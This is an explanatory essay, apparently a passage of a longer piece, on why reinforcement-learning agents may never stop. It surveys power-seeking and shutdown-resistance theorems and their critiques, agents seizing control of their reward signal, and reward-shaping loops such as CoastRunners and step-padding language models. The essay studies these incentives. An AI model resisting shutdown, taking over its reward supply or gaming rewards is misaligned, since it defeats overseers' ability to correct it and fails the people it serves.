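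Moving the condition into the objective causes a different problem. If the agent's goal is to be 99% confident, it can succeed by making itself confident without making any paperclips. Armstrong mentions a related failure in an agent that must never let its expected utility fall below the set level. Once it reaches that level, it can blind itself or switch itself off to avoid receiving evidence that would lower its expected utility. This agent does halt, but it might leave a real fault uncorrected.

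### When too much is as bad as too little

If the goal is at least 32 sound paperclips, making spares is another way to reduce doubt. When each clip has a 1% chance of being faulty, a batch of 32 has about a 72% chance of being entirely sound. With two spares, the chance of having at least 32 sound clips rises to 99.5%. Every further spare adds a little more, so an upper limit on the reward doesn't limit how many clips the agent makes.

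A goal of staying within a target range does bring the agent to a halt. Living things keep quantities such as body temperature and blood sugar within certain limits, which biologists call homeostasis. Designers can write objectives in the same form. Pihlakas (2024), in *From Homeostasis to Resource Sharing*, built small grid worlds to test this kind of objective. In one, the agent scores points for eating but loses points whenever the amount of food in its body is too low or too high. Pihlakas argues that such limits lower the stakes and so reduce the incentive for extreme actions. Pihlakas and Kuriakose (2025), in *BioBlue*, later tested language models on similar tasks.

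A target range limits how much the agent should eat at a time, but the agent has to keep returning to the target because its body keeps using up food. In *Modularity benefits reinforcement learning agents with competing homeostatic drives* (2022), the agents have several recurring internal needs and have to learn to meet them during a single run of 30,000 steps. Having several needs may reduce excessive checking, because an agent that has eaten enough can gain more by looking for water than by measuring its food again. However, the agent then moves on to another task instead of stopping.

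Whether the agent should ever switch itself off depends on what the objective counts afterwards. Suppose a broom has to keep a cauldron at 50 litres, and one litre evaporates each day. Its daily reward is minus the square of the difference from 50, so topping up the water every day earns 0 each time. If the objective still counts the water level after the broom switches off, the broom loses 1, 4, 9 and so on over the following days, so it should never stop. If the objective counts nothing after the switch-off, stopping today is as good as topping up the cauldron for ever, and subtracting even a tiny amount each day for electricity makes stopping better. If the designer then adds 1 to every day's reward to make success positive, and the amount subtracted for electricity is below 1, the broom should again go on for ever, even though the target has been 50 litres throughout.

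Learning to stay within a range can also be harder than learning to collect as much as possible. In Pihlakas's simplest world, where more food was always better, agents trained with a standard algorithm called DQN averaged 19.9 points, the same as a program with hand-written rules. When too much food also carried a penalty, the hand-written program scored 8.2, but the DQN agents scored about −91, no better than an agent that acted at random. On a map that stayed the same throughout training and testing, the best of them still scored −73. The hand-written program's score shows that a better policy existed, but the DQN agents didn't learn one in a million steps of training.

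### A capped reward and a run that doesn't end

An objective can also reward the agent for moving towards the target instead of for being there. In *Satisfied, Not Solving*, Metoyer (2026) used a reward of this type: the agent gains when its needs fall and loses the same amount when they grow back. The undiscounted total for a run is therefore the level of need at the start minus the level at the end. In Metoyer's experiments the starting level was 0.75, so the agent could earn at most 0.75 from its needs, however long it ran. Metoyer proves that the same limit holds with discounting.

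The agent also had a task with a definite end, which was to pick up a key, unlock a door and reach a goal within 640 steps. It received a further reward for success, which was larger the sooner it finished. Finding new views, picking up the key and opening the door reduced its needs. In some runs, Metoyer added an action that set all the needs to zero at once. Finishing the task was still the best plan by the agent's own measure. On all 200 layouts Metoyer checked, the best routes found used this action once or twice and then reached the goal, for a total discounted return of at least 1.46.

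The trained agents did much worse. With the extra action, only 2 of 80 training runs produced an agent that reliably solved the task, compared with 71 of 80 without it. The agents with the extra action took between 607 and 635 steps per attempt on average, and their discounted returns were about 0.7, less than half of what they could have earned by finishing. Their actions remained close to random, so these results don't show that they had worked out that continuing was better. Metoyer interprets the results as a failure to learn the task.

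Penalising the extra action led the agent to complete the task again, but the penalty had to be large enough for the learning algorithm. Metoyer calculated the best policy for a simplified version of the task, and it reached the goal at every penalty, including zero. In the full task, with a penalty of 0.01 per use, only 3 of 20 training runs succeeded and a typical attempt lasted 627 steps. With a penalty of 0.1, all 20 succeeded and a typical attempt took 35 steps.

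## Do most reward functions favour staying on over being shut down?

The paperclip maker and the broom have known objectives, so we can work out when they should stop. People who worry about future AI systems usually don't know which rewards those systems will pursue, so they have asked whether staying on would be best under most of the reward functions an agent might have.

Suppose an agent can settle in any one of ten states and stay there for ever. In one it is shut down, and in the other nine it is still on, perhaps idling in different rooms. Each state gives a fixed reward per step, drawn independently from the same continuous distribution. The agent maximises average reward, so the route it takes doesn't matter and it should settle in the state with the highest reward. Each state is equally likely to have the highest reward, so staying on is best nine times in ten.

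The figure of one in ten assumes that the reward for shutdown is drawn at random in the same way as the other nine. The usual convention instead fixes it at 0. Shutdown would then be best only if the other nine rewards were all negative, which happens one time in 512 if each is equally likely to be positive or negative. Drawing a reward for shutdown is reasonable if rewards depend on the state of the world, because the world carries on after the agent has gone. For example, an agent rewarded for a quiet building might do best by switching itself off.

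The example also doesn't require the agent to do any work. An agent that sits in a room for ever counts as staying on.

### Counting rearrangements of a reward

In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) proved a more general result that doesn't need independent draws. They represent shutdown as a terminal state, which leads only to itself, and compare it with other states where the agent can choose to stay but may also be able to leave.

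A reward function assigns a reward to each state. For example, one might give 5 to shutdown, 2 to resting in the kitchen and 1 to resting in the hall. There are six ways to assign these numbers to the three states. Shutdown gets the 5 in two of them, and one of the rooms gets it in the other four. Turner and colleagues call the set of all such rearrangements an orbit. They say that "most" reward functions favour an outcome if, in every orbit, at least as many rearrangements favour it as oppose it.

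The proof works by swapping rewards. If a rearrangement makes shutdown the best place to end up, swapping the rewards of shutdown and the kitchen produces one in which the kitchen is better than shutdown. Different rearrangements stay different after the swap, so in every orbit at least as many rearrangements favour ending up somewhere else as favour shutdown. If the agent has at least two other places to rest, then in some orbits the rearrangements that favour staying on outnumber those that favour shutdown. The full theorem also covers chance events and agents that circle among several states, because it uses the share of time that an agent spends in each state in the long run.

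The same reasoning applies to any single resting place. A robot that maximises average reward will tend not to end up idling in the exact centre of the kitchen, though it may pass through. An agent can't pass through shutdown, so to end up anywhere else it must avoid being shut down. Turner and colleagues illustrate this with a position in the video game Pac-Man. If the player goes left, a ghost kills it and the game stays on its final screen for ever. Going the other way leaves thousands of possible long-run outcomes. Most reward functions therefore favour staying alive, even though most of them look nothing like the game's usual score.

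How far ahead the agent looks also affects how often staying on is optimal. Suppose it can either shut down or enter a hallway that leads to nine rooms, and each state's reward, including the hallway's, is drawn independently from the same distribution. An agent that counts only the next reward compares shutdown with the hallway, so shutdown is best half the time. An agent that maximises average reward compares shutdown with the best of the nine rooms, so shutdown is best only one time in ten. One version of Turner and colleagues' result holds at every discount factor, but it requires symmetries that few environments have.

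The "power" in the paper's title is, roughly, the average reward per step that an optimal agent could get from a given state, averaged over the possible reward functions. If rewards are equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, an agent in the shutdown state gets 0.5 per step on average. An agent that can still choose among all ten resting states gets 10/11, or about 0.91. Turner and colleagues conclude that agents maximising average reward would generally stop people from deactivating them if they could. They also conjecture that when γ is close to 1, optimal policies tend to gather resources at the expense of other agents.

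Turner and colleagues acknowledge that their theorems concern optimal policies in finite environments whose state the agent can observe, while learned policies are rarely optimal in complex environments. They also note that designers don't choose rearrangements of a reward function at random, but usually try to specify a good reward. Even so, they think it may be hard to find the rewards that don't encourage harmful power-seeking.

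### Redrawing the shutdown state

Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, argues that how many reward functions favour staying on depends on how the environment is modelled. His example replaces the single shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of states in which the agent does only harmless things such as counting sheep. The agent can move between any two dream states but can never leave Dreamland. If Dreamland is large enough, the theorem implies that most reward functions favour going there.

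In the ten-state example, replacing shutdown with 90 dream states would leave 99 states where the agent could settle. If their rewards were all drawn independently, the best state would be in Dreamland 90 times in 99. The odds that leaving the nine rooms is optimal would go from nine to one against to ten to one in favour, even though the rooms had not changed.

Thorstad thinks defenders of the theorem have two possible answers, and that both weaken their case. If they accept that most agents would enter Dreamland, designers could remove the danger by building it and teaching agents about it. If they reply that an intelligent agent would see that the dream states are much alike and value them similarly, then the number of states doesn't determine what the agent is likely to prefer. In that case, shutdown being a single state is weak evidence that agents will avoid it.

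The second answer seems right to Thorstad, and it also affects the nine rooms. If all the dream states must have the same reward, Dreamland is again best one time in ten. But if the rooms must also share one reward, because the agent doesn't care where it idles, Dreamland is best half the time. The odds thus depend on which differences between states the agent's reward is likely to reflect. The theorem doesn't address this, because it weights every rearrangement equally.

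Thorstad also objects to the step from avoiding shutdown to seizing resources. Power in Turner and colleagues' sense is the ability to achieve one's goals, whatever they are, and an agent could want it to save the whales. The agent would need a further motive to disempower humanity. Thorstad has many uses for money but wouldn't rob a bank to get it, because things like fairness and the welfare of others also matter. This objection doesn't refute the theorem about shutdown, but it limits what the theorem implies about a wider catastrophe.

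### Random goals and the value of staying alive

The theorem formalises an older idea called instrumental convergence, that agents with very different goals would find the same means useful. In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow tests this idea without representing goals as rewards added up over time. He imagines a superintelligent agent, Sia, whose desires are sampled at random from all possible desires, and calculates which choices she is more likely to make.

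In a single decision between two options with different consequences, Sia is equally likely to prefer either option, even if one is to destroy herself. In a series of decisions, she is biased towards choices that leave her more choices later. Suppose she is offered a different prize each day for ten days, and the game ends when she takes one. Taking the first prize is best only if she likes it more than any of the other nine, so nine times in ten she should wait. The calculation is the same as for the ten resting states.

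But a bias towards keeping options open can lead an agent to risk its life. In another of Gallow's examples, Sia can take a safe option, which keeps her alive and ends the game, or play Russian roulette with a one in six chance of death. If she survives, she faces the same choice again. If she settles on a complete plan at the start and sticks to it, she is more likely to play, all else being equal, because only one plan takes the safe option immediately and all the others begin with a round of roulette.

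Gallow finds two other biases. Sia tends to preserve her present desires, which might lead her to resist a shutdown meant to change them. When she has three or more options, she also tends to favour those with more certain results, because the expected utility of an uncertain option is an average over many outcomes and so is less likely to be extremely high. This second bias might favour shutdown, since the future may be more predictable without a powerful new agent in it.

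Gallow also points out that an option can be more likely than its rivals without being likely. A person who has to pick a number between one and a billion is more likely to choose 500,000,000 than 456,034, but will probably choose neither. He proves that with *n* options, each has a probability of at least 1/2ⁿ⁻¹ of being Sia's favourite. With ten options this minimum is 1/512. Shutdown has the same probability of being best in the ten-state example when its reward is fixed at 0 and the others are equally likely to be positive or negative.

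Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, partially defends instrumental convergence in reply to Gallow and to earlier work by Thorstad. He argues that a dead agent can only do nothing, while a living agent could also do nothing and, with some idealisation, bring about the same results. The living agent therefore has every option that death would leave it, and usually others. Whatever its goals are, its best option can't be worse than the one it would have if dead.

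Tarsney proves that an agent with random goals is more likely to choose survival than death whenever survival adds at least one new possibility. He assumes that no outcome is more likely than another to be the agent's favourite, that any pattern of preferences is possible, and that the agent isn't indifferent to everything. If survival also lets the agent shift the probabilities of outcomes slightly in every direction, it is almost certain to choose survival, and it will accept some risk or sacrifice to do so.

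This argument avoids some of the difficulty with Dreamland, because the number of states in which an agent can be off doesn't matter if they all lead to the same outcomes. But it requires that staying on lets the agent achieve whatever shutdown would achieve. If a cleaning robot has to pay for its electricity, standing still costs more than being off. If it can switch itself off later, though, staying on for now costs it only the electricity it uses while waiting.

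Many real choices don't fit this pattern, because each option makes something possible that the other rules out. Tarsney proves that no complete ranking by power could then predict what an agent with unknown goals will choose. Suppose there are four possible outcomes. One option lets the agent rule out any single outcome, leaving the other three equally likely. The other lets it raise the probability of any outcome to 1/2, leaving 1/6 for each of the rest. An agent that finds three outcomes perfect and one worthless should take the first option, which makes a perfect outcome certain, while the second gives it a probability of only 5/6. An agent that finds one outcome perfect and three worthless should take the second, which raises the probability of the perfect outcome from 1/3 to 1/2. Neither option gives both agents more power to get what they want.

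Tarsney therefore thinks that instrumental convergence is most predictive for agents with a good chance of gaining near-absolute power, the ability to bring about almost any outcome. It is much less predictive for agents in a world like the present one, where grabbing power is risky and rules out other things an agent might want, such as a quiet life. He adds that he hasn't shown that the goals of real AI systems will be anything like random. Gallow and Tarsney agree on much of the mathematics, but Gallow stresses that a small bias doesn't make catastrophe the default, while Tarsney notes that a fifty-fifty chance of power-seeking in the first superintelligent agent would be enough to worry about.

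Sharadin's *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence* makes a more basic objection to Nick Bostrom's version of the idea, which is that such arguments need an account of what it means to promote a goal. Tarsney's formal model uses expected utility as that account, but assumes that agents maximise it.

### From possible rewards to trained agents

An agent that gets a reward of 3 per step after shutdown, 2 in one room and 1 in another should shut down, however many rearrangements of those rewards would favour a room. Thorstad uses an example like this to argue that we can't predict what a particular agent will do from the count of rearrangements alone. For the count to be relevant, someone would have to show that the agent could easily have ended up with one of the other arrangements. Thorstad would rather help an old lady across the street than rob her, and doesn't think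 a slightly different upbringing could easily have reversed those values. Adding blackmail and murder to the list of options would multiply the rearrangements that favour a crime without making a crime much more likely.

Krakovna and Kramar (2023), in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, try to connect the count with training. They assume that an agent learns its own reward function, which may differ from the one its designers used. The learned function must make the agent's behaviour in training optimal, but several functions may do this. In the video game CoinRun, for example, researchers rewarded an agent for reaching a coin that was always at the end of the level. A reward function for reaching the coin and one for reaching the end both fit this training. When the researchers moved the coin, the agent ignored it and ran to the end.

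Krakovna and Kramar then put the agent in a new situation, where it can shut down or go on to other states. It never visited these states in training, and it can't return to any it did visit. Its behaviour in training therefore places no limits on the rewards it has learned for the new states. Swapping two of those rewards gives another reward function that fits the training equally well.

In their model, an agent that shuts down collects the reward for shutdown once, while one that stays on can collect the reward for some other state repeatedly. Suppose the reward is 10 for shutdown and 1 per step at a charging dock, and γ is 0.8. Staying at the dock for ever is worth 1/(1 − 0.8) = 5, so the agent should shut down. If the two rewards are swapped, shutdown is worth 1 and staying at the dock is worth 50, so the agent should stay on. The swap always has this effect if rewards are never negative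 and the visits to the other state, weighted by γ, add up to more than 1.

If *n* states meet this condition, each reward function that favours shutdown has *n* partners that favour staying on, so at least *n*/(*n* + 1) of the reward functions that fit the training favour staying on. With nine such states, the share is at least nine in ten. Krakovna and Kramar assume that training is equally likely to produce any of these reward functions, so this share is also the probability that the agent avoids shutdown.

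More states meet the condition as γ approaches 1. Suppose the agent reaches a resting place after 50 steps. At γ = 0.9, all the visits from then on have a combined weight of about 0.06, so the swap may not work. At γ = 0.95, the weight is about 1.6, and the resting place counts towards *n*. When γ is extremely close to 1, the swap is hardly needed, because any positive reward that the agent can collect for ever will eventually add up to more than a single reward for shutdown. This is the general rule when rewards are never negative.

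The result can fail if rewards may be negative. Suppose shutdown gives −1 once and the dock gives −2 per step. At γ = 0.8, shutting down gives a total of −1 and staying gives −10. Swapping the two rewards changes these totals to −2 and −5, so shutdown is still better. Krakovna and Kramar list non-negative rewards among their simplifying assumptions, along with a finite environment, a high discount factor, a complete break between training and the new situation, and a random choice among the goals that fit the training. They would like later work to relax these assumptions and examine how likely they are to hold.

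In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, Thorstad disputes Krakovna and Kramar's assumption that an agent chooses at random in new situations. A person who has learned not to steal goats or garden snakes is unlikely to steal an unattended albino snake, even if they have never seen one. Under the assumption, an artificial agent would be no more likely to walk away than to steal the snake, and further options, such as using it to frighten children, would make the agent even less likely to walk away. Thorstad argues that modern systems learn general features of situations, such as what theft is, and apply them to new cases.

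CoinRun fits this reply fairly well. The agent learned the wrong goal, but one closely tied to what had earned reward in training, not an arbitrary assignment of rewards to unfamiliar states. The example shows that training can fail to determine an agent's goal, but it doesn't support the nine-in-ten figure, which holds only if every assignment is equally likely. Thorstad concedes that there may be a real, related problem, since agents might get little experience of shutdown requests during training.

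### Preferring an unpressed button

A theorem that Elliott Thornley published in 2024 does not depend on counting reward functions. As Thorstad describes it, the theorem concerns an agent that can leave its shutdown button alone, try to prevent somebody from pressing it, or try to get it pressed. If the agent prefers what it expects to happen when the button stays unpressed, it will reliably choose to prevent the press, and if it prefers what it expects to happen after a press, it will reliably cause one.

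Suppose the probability that the button is pressed is 0.5 if the agent leaves it alone, 0.1 if the agent tries to prevent the press, and 0.9 if it tries to cause it. If the result is worth 10 when the button stays unpressed and 0 otherwise, leaving the button alone is worth 5, trying to prevent the press is worth 9, and trying to cause it is worth 1. Prevention would still be best if the result were worth only 0.01 more with the button unpressed than with it pressed. The theorem doesn't require numerical values like these, because all three actions lead to the same two prospects and differ only in how likely each one is.

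Thornley makes six assumptions about the agent. Its preference between two options doesn't depend on what else is available. Its preferences are transitive, so if it likes A at least as much as B and B at least as much as C, it likes A at least as much as C. It prefers a higher chance of the better prospect, and it doesn't mind if probability moves between prospects it finds equally good. It plans by predicting its own later choices and working backwards. Finally, it cares what it does to the button only because of what happens as a result.

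The last assumption rules out any dislike of interfering and any effort it takes. Suppose interfering reduced the agent's reward by 1 in the example above. Because interfering changes the probability of a press by 0.4, it would be worthwhile only if an unpressed button were worth over 2.5 more than a pressed one, so a slight preference for staying on would not be enough.

The theorem also leaves open how many agents prefer an unpressed button. With an electricity charge of 0.5, the cleaning robot prefers the button unpressed only while the floor is dirty. Once the floor is clean, the robot would switch itself off anyway, so it has no reason to prevent or cause a button press. An agent for which running for ever is always best would prefer an unpressed button in every situation.

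Thorstad's main objection is that preferences can depend on a request. A dog may prefer eating something foul to leaving it, but prefer to drop it once told to. Requests can also change an agent's beliefs. Suppose shutting down is worth 0 and continuing is worth 10, but continuing carries a small chance of a disaster that would subtract 1,000. If the agent thinks that chance is one in a thousand, continuing is worth 9. If an urgent request to shut down raises its estimate to one in twenty, continuing is worth −40, and the agent should help with the shutdown. This agent can satisfy all of Thornley's assumptions. An agent that also cares about respecting people's wishes would violate the last assumption, because it would mind interfering with the button after a request.

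Both replies require the agent's objective to include something that people care about. If a disaster has no effect on the cleaning robot's reward, a warning about one gives it no reason to stop. Thornley argues that it would be hard to create agents that always do what people want, or to train them specifically not to tamper with shutdown buttons. Thorstad answers that sometimes disobeying is very different from ignoring an emphatic warning of catastrophe. The dispute is therefore about which objectives designers can instil, whereas the theorem takes the objective as given. Thornley proposes training agents to have no preference between runs of different lengths.

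### Securing the supply of reward

An agent might also resist shutdown because it has come to treat the reward signal itself as its goal. *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* (Cohen, Hutter and Osborne, 2022) considers an idealised agent that learns its goal from the rewards it observes. Suppose people send it a large reward whenever something in the world satisfies them. The agent may conclude that the improvement in the world satisfied them, or that sending the reward did. No observation can refute the second explanation, because every reward for an improvement is also a reward that somebody sent. The agent therefore has an incentive to take control of the signal.

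Once it controls the signal, it can still lose it. Suppose the agent receives 1 a day, with a 1% chance each night that somebody cuts it off for good. At γ = 0.999, its expected return is about 91, while a completely secure supply would be worth 1,000. It could spend 0.9 a day on security and still come out ahead. At γ = 0.5, the return is 1.98 without security and 2 with it, so the agent should spend less than 0.01 a day. This is why a long horizon matters, and why Cohen and colleagues discuss myopia, or caring only about the near future, as one possible remedy. (They also discuss imitation learning and several others, and have concerns about all of them.)

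According to the University of Oxford's announcement of the paper, *Future AI could present a serious danger to humans*, a sufficiently advanced agent of this kind would outcompete people for resources such as energy, leaving none for growing food. The reasoning resembles the argument about the broom and the cauldron, since there may always be another way to make the reward slightly more certain.

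The argument assumes that the agent thinks of the explanation on which the signal is the goal, doesn't start with a strong bias against it, and finds it worthwhile to test it by interfering. It also assumes that the agent has some way to take control. Towards AI's *Can Reinforcement Learning Agents Learn to Game The System?*, which summarises the paper, notes that this may not be true of a system with few available actions. The summary also lists the premise that a sufficiently advanced agent would probably beat weaker opponents in any contest it could win, and compares people's chances with those of playing Go against the program AlphaGo.

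The range of rewards also matters. Suppose rewards run from −1 to 0 and shutdown counts as 0. An agent with full control of its reward signal can give itself 0 for ever, but it would receive the same after shutdown, so it has no reason to protect its supply of reward.

A more general objection is that a trained system may not pursue reward at all. Training uses reward to adjust a system's behaviour, but the system may learn to pursue something else, as the CoinRun agent apparently did. Alexander Turner, who proved the theorem about optimal policies with colleagues, wrote a 2022 essay on this subject, *Reward is not the optimization target*. Krakovna and Kramar cite the essay as a reason why results about most reward functions don't immediately apply to trained agents, and an interviewer raised the question with Cohen in Hear This Idea's *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*.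 If the objection is right, a system trained with reward could still resist shutdown to pursue whatever goal it did learn, but it would have no particular reason to secure the reward signal.

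## How can rewards for progress produce an agent that never finishes?

Rewarding an agent for getting closer to its goal may give it a reason never to reach it. Designers often add smaller rewards like these along the way, a practice called reward shaping, because an agent learns slowly if its only reward comes at the end. At first it acts more or less at random, so it may take a very long time to reach the goal even once, and until then it has nothing to learn from.

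Klassen (2016), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, gives the example of an agent that rides a bicycle along a row of four positions, with a goal just past the fourth. Each move has a reward of −1, except the move into the goal, which has a reward of 100. Riding straight there from the first position has an undiscounted return of 97. To speed up learning, the designer adds 3 to the reward for each move to the right along the row, which raises the return to 106. But a move to the left still has a reward of −1, and the move back to the right now has a reward of 2, so each round trip adds 1 to the return. The agent therefore always gains by making another round trip before it finishes, and if it keeps making them forever, its return grows without limit.

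With the bonus, whether the agent should ever finish depends on the discount factor γ. At γ = 0.99, riding back and forth beside the goal for ever is worth about 49, so the agent should take the 100 for finishing. At γ = 0.999, it is worth about 499, so the agent should never finish. This can happen even though the bonus is small compared with the 100 and looks safer than a constant added to every reward, because the agent gets it only for moving in the right direction.

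### A bicycle and a boat

The example is a simplified version of a real experiment. Randløv and Alstrøm (1998), in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, wanted an agent to balance a simulated bicycle and ride it to a goal. In their first attempts, they rewarded the agent for driving towards the goal but did not penalise it for driving away. The agent rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around its starting point. (Some later accounts place the circles around the goal, but Klassen quotes the original description.)

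The bicycle gets closer to the goal on half of each lap and further away on the other half. If the reward is proportional to the distance gained, the agent earns 40 metres' worth of reward for each lap of a circle with a 20-metre radius, even though it ends the lap where it began. Randløv and Alstrøm did eventually get the bicycle to the goal.

OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes the best-known case, an agent trained on the boat-racing video game CoastRunners. Players are meant to finish the race quickly and ahead of the other boats, but the game awards points for hitting targets along the route, not for progress around the course. The agent found a lagoon where it could turn in a large circle and repeatedly knock over three targets just as they reappeared. It scored on average 20% more than human players, even though it kept catching fire, crashing into other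 boats and going the wrong way.

DeepMind (2020) describes the points for targets as a shaping reward that changed the optimal policy. However, the points were the game's own score, not something OpenAI had added to guide the agent. OpenAI had assumed that a high score would mean finishing the race. It notes that the agent scored higher by circling than a boat could by completing the course in the normal way, though this doesn't prove that circling was the best possible policy.

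Language models can collect partial credit in a similar way. Some developers train them with a process reward model, a second model that scores each step of a solution. According to *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (2026), models trained on such rewards often repeat early steps that are known to earn credit. The paper's scoring scheme gives 1 for a correct answer and subtracts 0.3 from a response that loops without reaching one. In *Linking Process to Outcome* (2025), rewards under two step-by-step scoring methods rose quickly while the answers became repetitive and less accurate.

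Averaging the scores instead of adding them up doesn't solve the problem. If three steps out of four are sound, the average is 0.75, but adding six trivial but sound steps raises it to 0.9. In one of the methods tested in *ScalePRM* (2025), the average step score made up 40% of the reward, and the number of steps per solution rose steadily during training. *Stop Summation* (2025) describes the opposite effect, in which a scoring rule penalised responses with more steps and the model learned to write its whole solution as a single, extremely long step. In practice, developers limit the length of a response, so these models padded their work but could not continue for ever.

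### Bonuses that cancel

One way to prevent loops is to reward each piece of progress only once. In *Learning to Navigate in Cities Without a Map* (2018), an agent moves through a network of street views and receives its main reward within 100 metres of the goal. Smaller rewards start at 200 metres and increase as it approaches. The agent can collect these smaller rewards only once at each place, and only while it is getting closer, so going round in circles brings no further reward. It may still collect slightly more by taking a longer route that passes more places.

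Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found a type of bonus that doesn't change the optimal policy at all. The designer gives each state *s* a number Φ(*s*), called its potential, which is usually higher for states that seem more promising. When the agent moves from state *s* to state *s′*, it receives its ordinary reward plus

F = γΦ(*s′*) − Φ(*s*).

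Suppose the agent goes from A to B to C and back to A. Without discounting, its bonuses add up to

[Φ(B) − Φ(A)] + [Φ(C) − Φ(B)] + [Φ(A) − Φ(C)] = 0.

Around any loop, each potential is added once and subtracted once, so the bonuses cancel. Klassen gives the bicycle's four positions potentials of 0, 3, 6 and 9. A move to the right still earns a bonus of 3, but a move to the left now loses 3 on top of the usual 1 for any move. Moving right and then back therefore loses 2 in total, as it did before the designer added any bonuses.

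With discounting, the bonuses around a loop may not add up to exactly zero, but they still give the agent no reason to go round it. Grześ (2017), in *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, shows this by adding up the bonuses over a run of *N* steps. All the potentials in the middle cancel, which leaves

γᴺΦ(last state) − Φ(first state).

The agent can't change the potential of the first state. If the run never ends and γ is below 1, the other term shrinks to zero as *N* grows. If the run ends, that term is zero only if the last state has a potential of zero. Setting Φ to zero at every terminal state therefore makes the total bonus the same for every run from a given start, whether the agent finishes early, late or never.

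Other values can change which exit the agent chooses. In Grześ's example, one exit has a reward of 0 and a potential of 1,000, while another has a reward of 100 and a potential of 10. From a starting state with a potential of 0, the first exit returns 1,000γ and the second returns 100 + 10γ. The agent should therefore choose the exit with the lower reward whenever γ is above 10/99, or about 0.1. With both potentials set to zero, the returns are again 0 and 100.

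A time limit can cause a similar mistake because, as Grześ points out, the state in which it cuts off a run also counts as a last state. Suppose that moving the bicycle is free and the goal is worth only 5 and has a potential of zero, but the designer forgets to reset the potential when time runs out. An agent that starts in the first position gets 5 if it reaches the goal, but keeps a bonus of 9 if it is next to the goal when time runs out, so it does better to wait there. Resetting the potential to zero at the time limit removes that bonus and makes finishing the best choice again.

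Continuing a constant bonus after the end fixes the problem it causes, and this fix follows the same rule. At γ = 0.99, a potential of −200 in every ordinary state and zero at the end has the same effect as adding a reward of 2 per step for ever.

Ng and colleagues also proved that any other form of bonus can make a worse policy optimal in some environment, so a designer can use one safely only by assuming more about the environment. For example, a one-off bonus for a subgoal is harmless if every sensible route passes through the subgoal exactly once.

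Their guarantee applies to optimal policies, and agents may still learn badly. Suppose a designer sets the potential to minus the distance to the goal. A step towards the goal then earns a bonus of about 1, but an agent that falls into lava ten steps from it ends its run and gets a bonus of 10. This doesn't make falling in a good policy, because the agent would collect the same total bonus on any other route, but early in training it may not have learned that. *Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance* (2026) examines how setting the potential to zero at terminal states affects rewards in worlds with lava. It also notes that a potential based on distance can lead an agent towards a wall that is in its way.

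Klassen explains that the ideal potential would be the value of each state, meaning the expected return of the best policy from that state. With bonuses based on value, an agent could find the best action by looking one step ahead. But calculating these values amounts to solving the original problem, so designers have to use estimates.

### When means count as ends

A state's value works well as a potential but can work very badly as a reward. In the bicycle example, a position close to the goal has a high value because the agent can soon collect the reward of 100. If the designer rewarded the agent with that value for every step it spent there, the agent would have no reason to move on.

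Systems that learn their rewards from people can make this mistake. OpenAI suggested that a very small amount of human feedback might have stopped the boat from circling. In a common version of this method, people watch pairs of short clips of an agent's behaviour and choose the clip they prefer from each pair. An algorithm then fits a reward function to their choices, on the assumption that people tend to prefer the clip with the higher total reward.

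But people also consider what is likely to happen after a clip ends. Van Roy (2025), in *Reward Learning*, gives the example of a robot that has to reach treasure in the corner of a grid, the only square that gives a reward. If neither of two clips reaches the treasure, the standard method assumes that people have no preference, but they would probably choose the clip in which the robot gets closer. The method can fit that choice only by assigning higher rewards to squares near the treasure.

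Henrik Marklund, Alex Infanger and Benjamin Van Roy analysed this problem in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*. They assume that people judge a clip by the rewards in it plus the value of the state it ends in. If each pair of clips shows two different moves from the same starting state, the reward for that state is the same in both, so people's choices depend only on the values of the states the moves lead to. With unlimited data that link all the states, the standard algorithm then learns a reward equal to value plus a constant.

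Their main example has three abstract states, which a courier robot illustrates well. The robot waits at a depot, where it receives a reward of 0 per step and has a 1 in 50 chance at each step of being given a parcel. It receives −1 for each step it carries the parcel and 20 for delivering it. After a delivery, the robot always returns to the depot. While it has a parcel, it can either deliver it at the next step or keep driving with it.

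A robot that delivers every parcel spends an average of 50 steps at the depot for each one, then one step on the road and one making the delivery. It earns 20 − 1 = 19 every 52 steps. Suppose the learned reward is right about everything except driving with a parcel, which it rewards with 1 instead of −1. It is then a proxy reward, because it differs from what people want. Under this proxy reward, the robot earns 21 every 52 steps if it delivers, but it can earn 1 on every step if it keeps driving with a parcel.

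| What the robot does | Average reward by the proxy | Average true reward |
|---|---|---|
| Stays at the depot | 0 | 0 |
| Delivers every parcel | 21/52, or about 0.40 | 19/52, or about 0.37 |
| Drives around with its first parcel for ever | 1 | −1 |

The policy that earns the most proxy reward therefore earns the least true reward. Delivering a parcel still earns 20 times as much proxy reward as a step on the road, but the robot then has to wait a long time for another parcel. It would do best to keep driving even if a step on the road earned only 0.4, or 2% of the reward for a delivery.

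Marklund and colleagues also consider learned rewards that are a weighted mixture of true reward and value. In the courier example, a weight of just over 7% on value is enough to make the robot keep its parcel. They prove that any fixed weight above zero has this effect if the reward for the goal is large enough and the chance of leaving the common state (here the depot) is small enough.

If the algorithm learns value alone, the mistake is much larger. With the depot set to 0, the learned reward is about 18.3 per step for driving with a parcel and 19.6 for delivering it. Driving for ever then averages 18.3 per step, while delivering every parcel averages about 0.7. Using the same numbers as potentials would be harmless, because the robot would receive a large bonus when it picked up a parcel and a small one when it delivered it, then lose both when it returned to the depot. Driving around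 would earn no bonus, and the robot would still lose 1 per step.

### Where this might happen

Marklund and colleagues identify two features that make an environment vulnerable. The agent can rarely visit high-reward states, and it can easily stay in or return to states with a high value but a low true reward. They find both in the video game Montezuma's Revenge, where a player has to use a ladder to get a key and complete the level. In a 2018 experiment by Borja Ibarz and colleagues, an agent trained on a reward learned from people stayed on the top rung indefinitely. Completing the level would have ended the game, but there was no limit on how long the agent could stay on the ladder.

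Another hypothetical example is an AI therapist for people with obsessive-compulsive disorder. A human therapist may ask a patient to resist washing their hands for a minute, then for longer and longer periods. If the learned reward function rewards each short success, the system may keep setting one-minute exercises, because a cured patient would leave and bring no further reward. A company could correct this once it noticed, but the system might then find another intermediate step to repeat.

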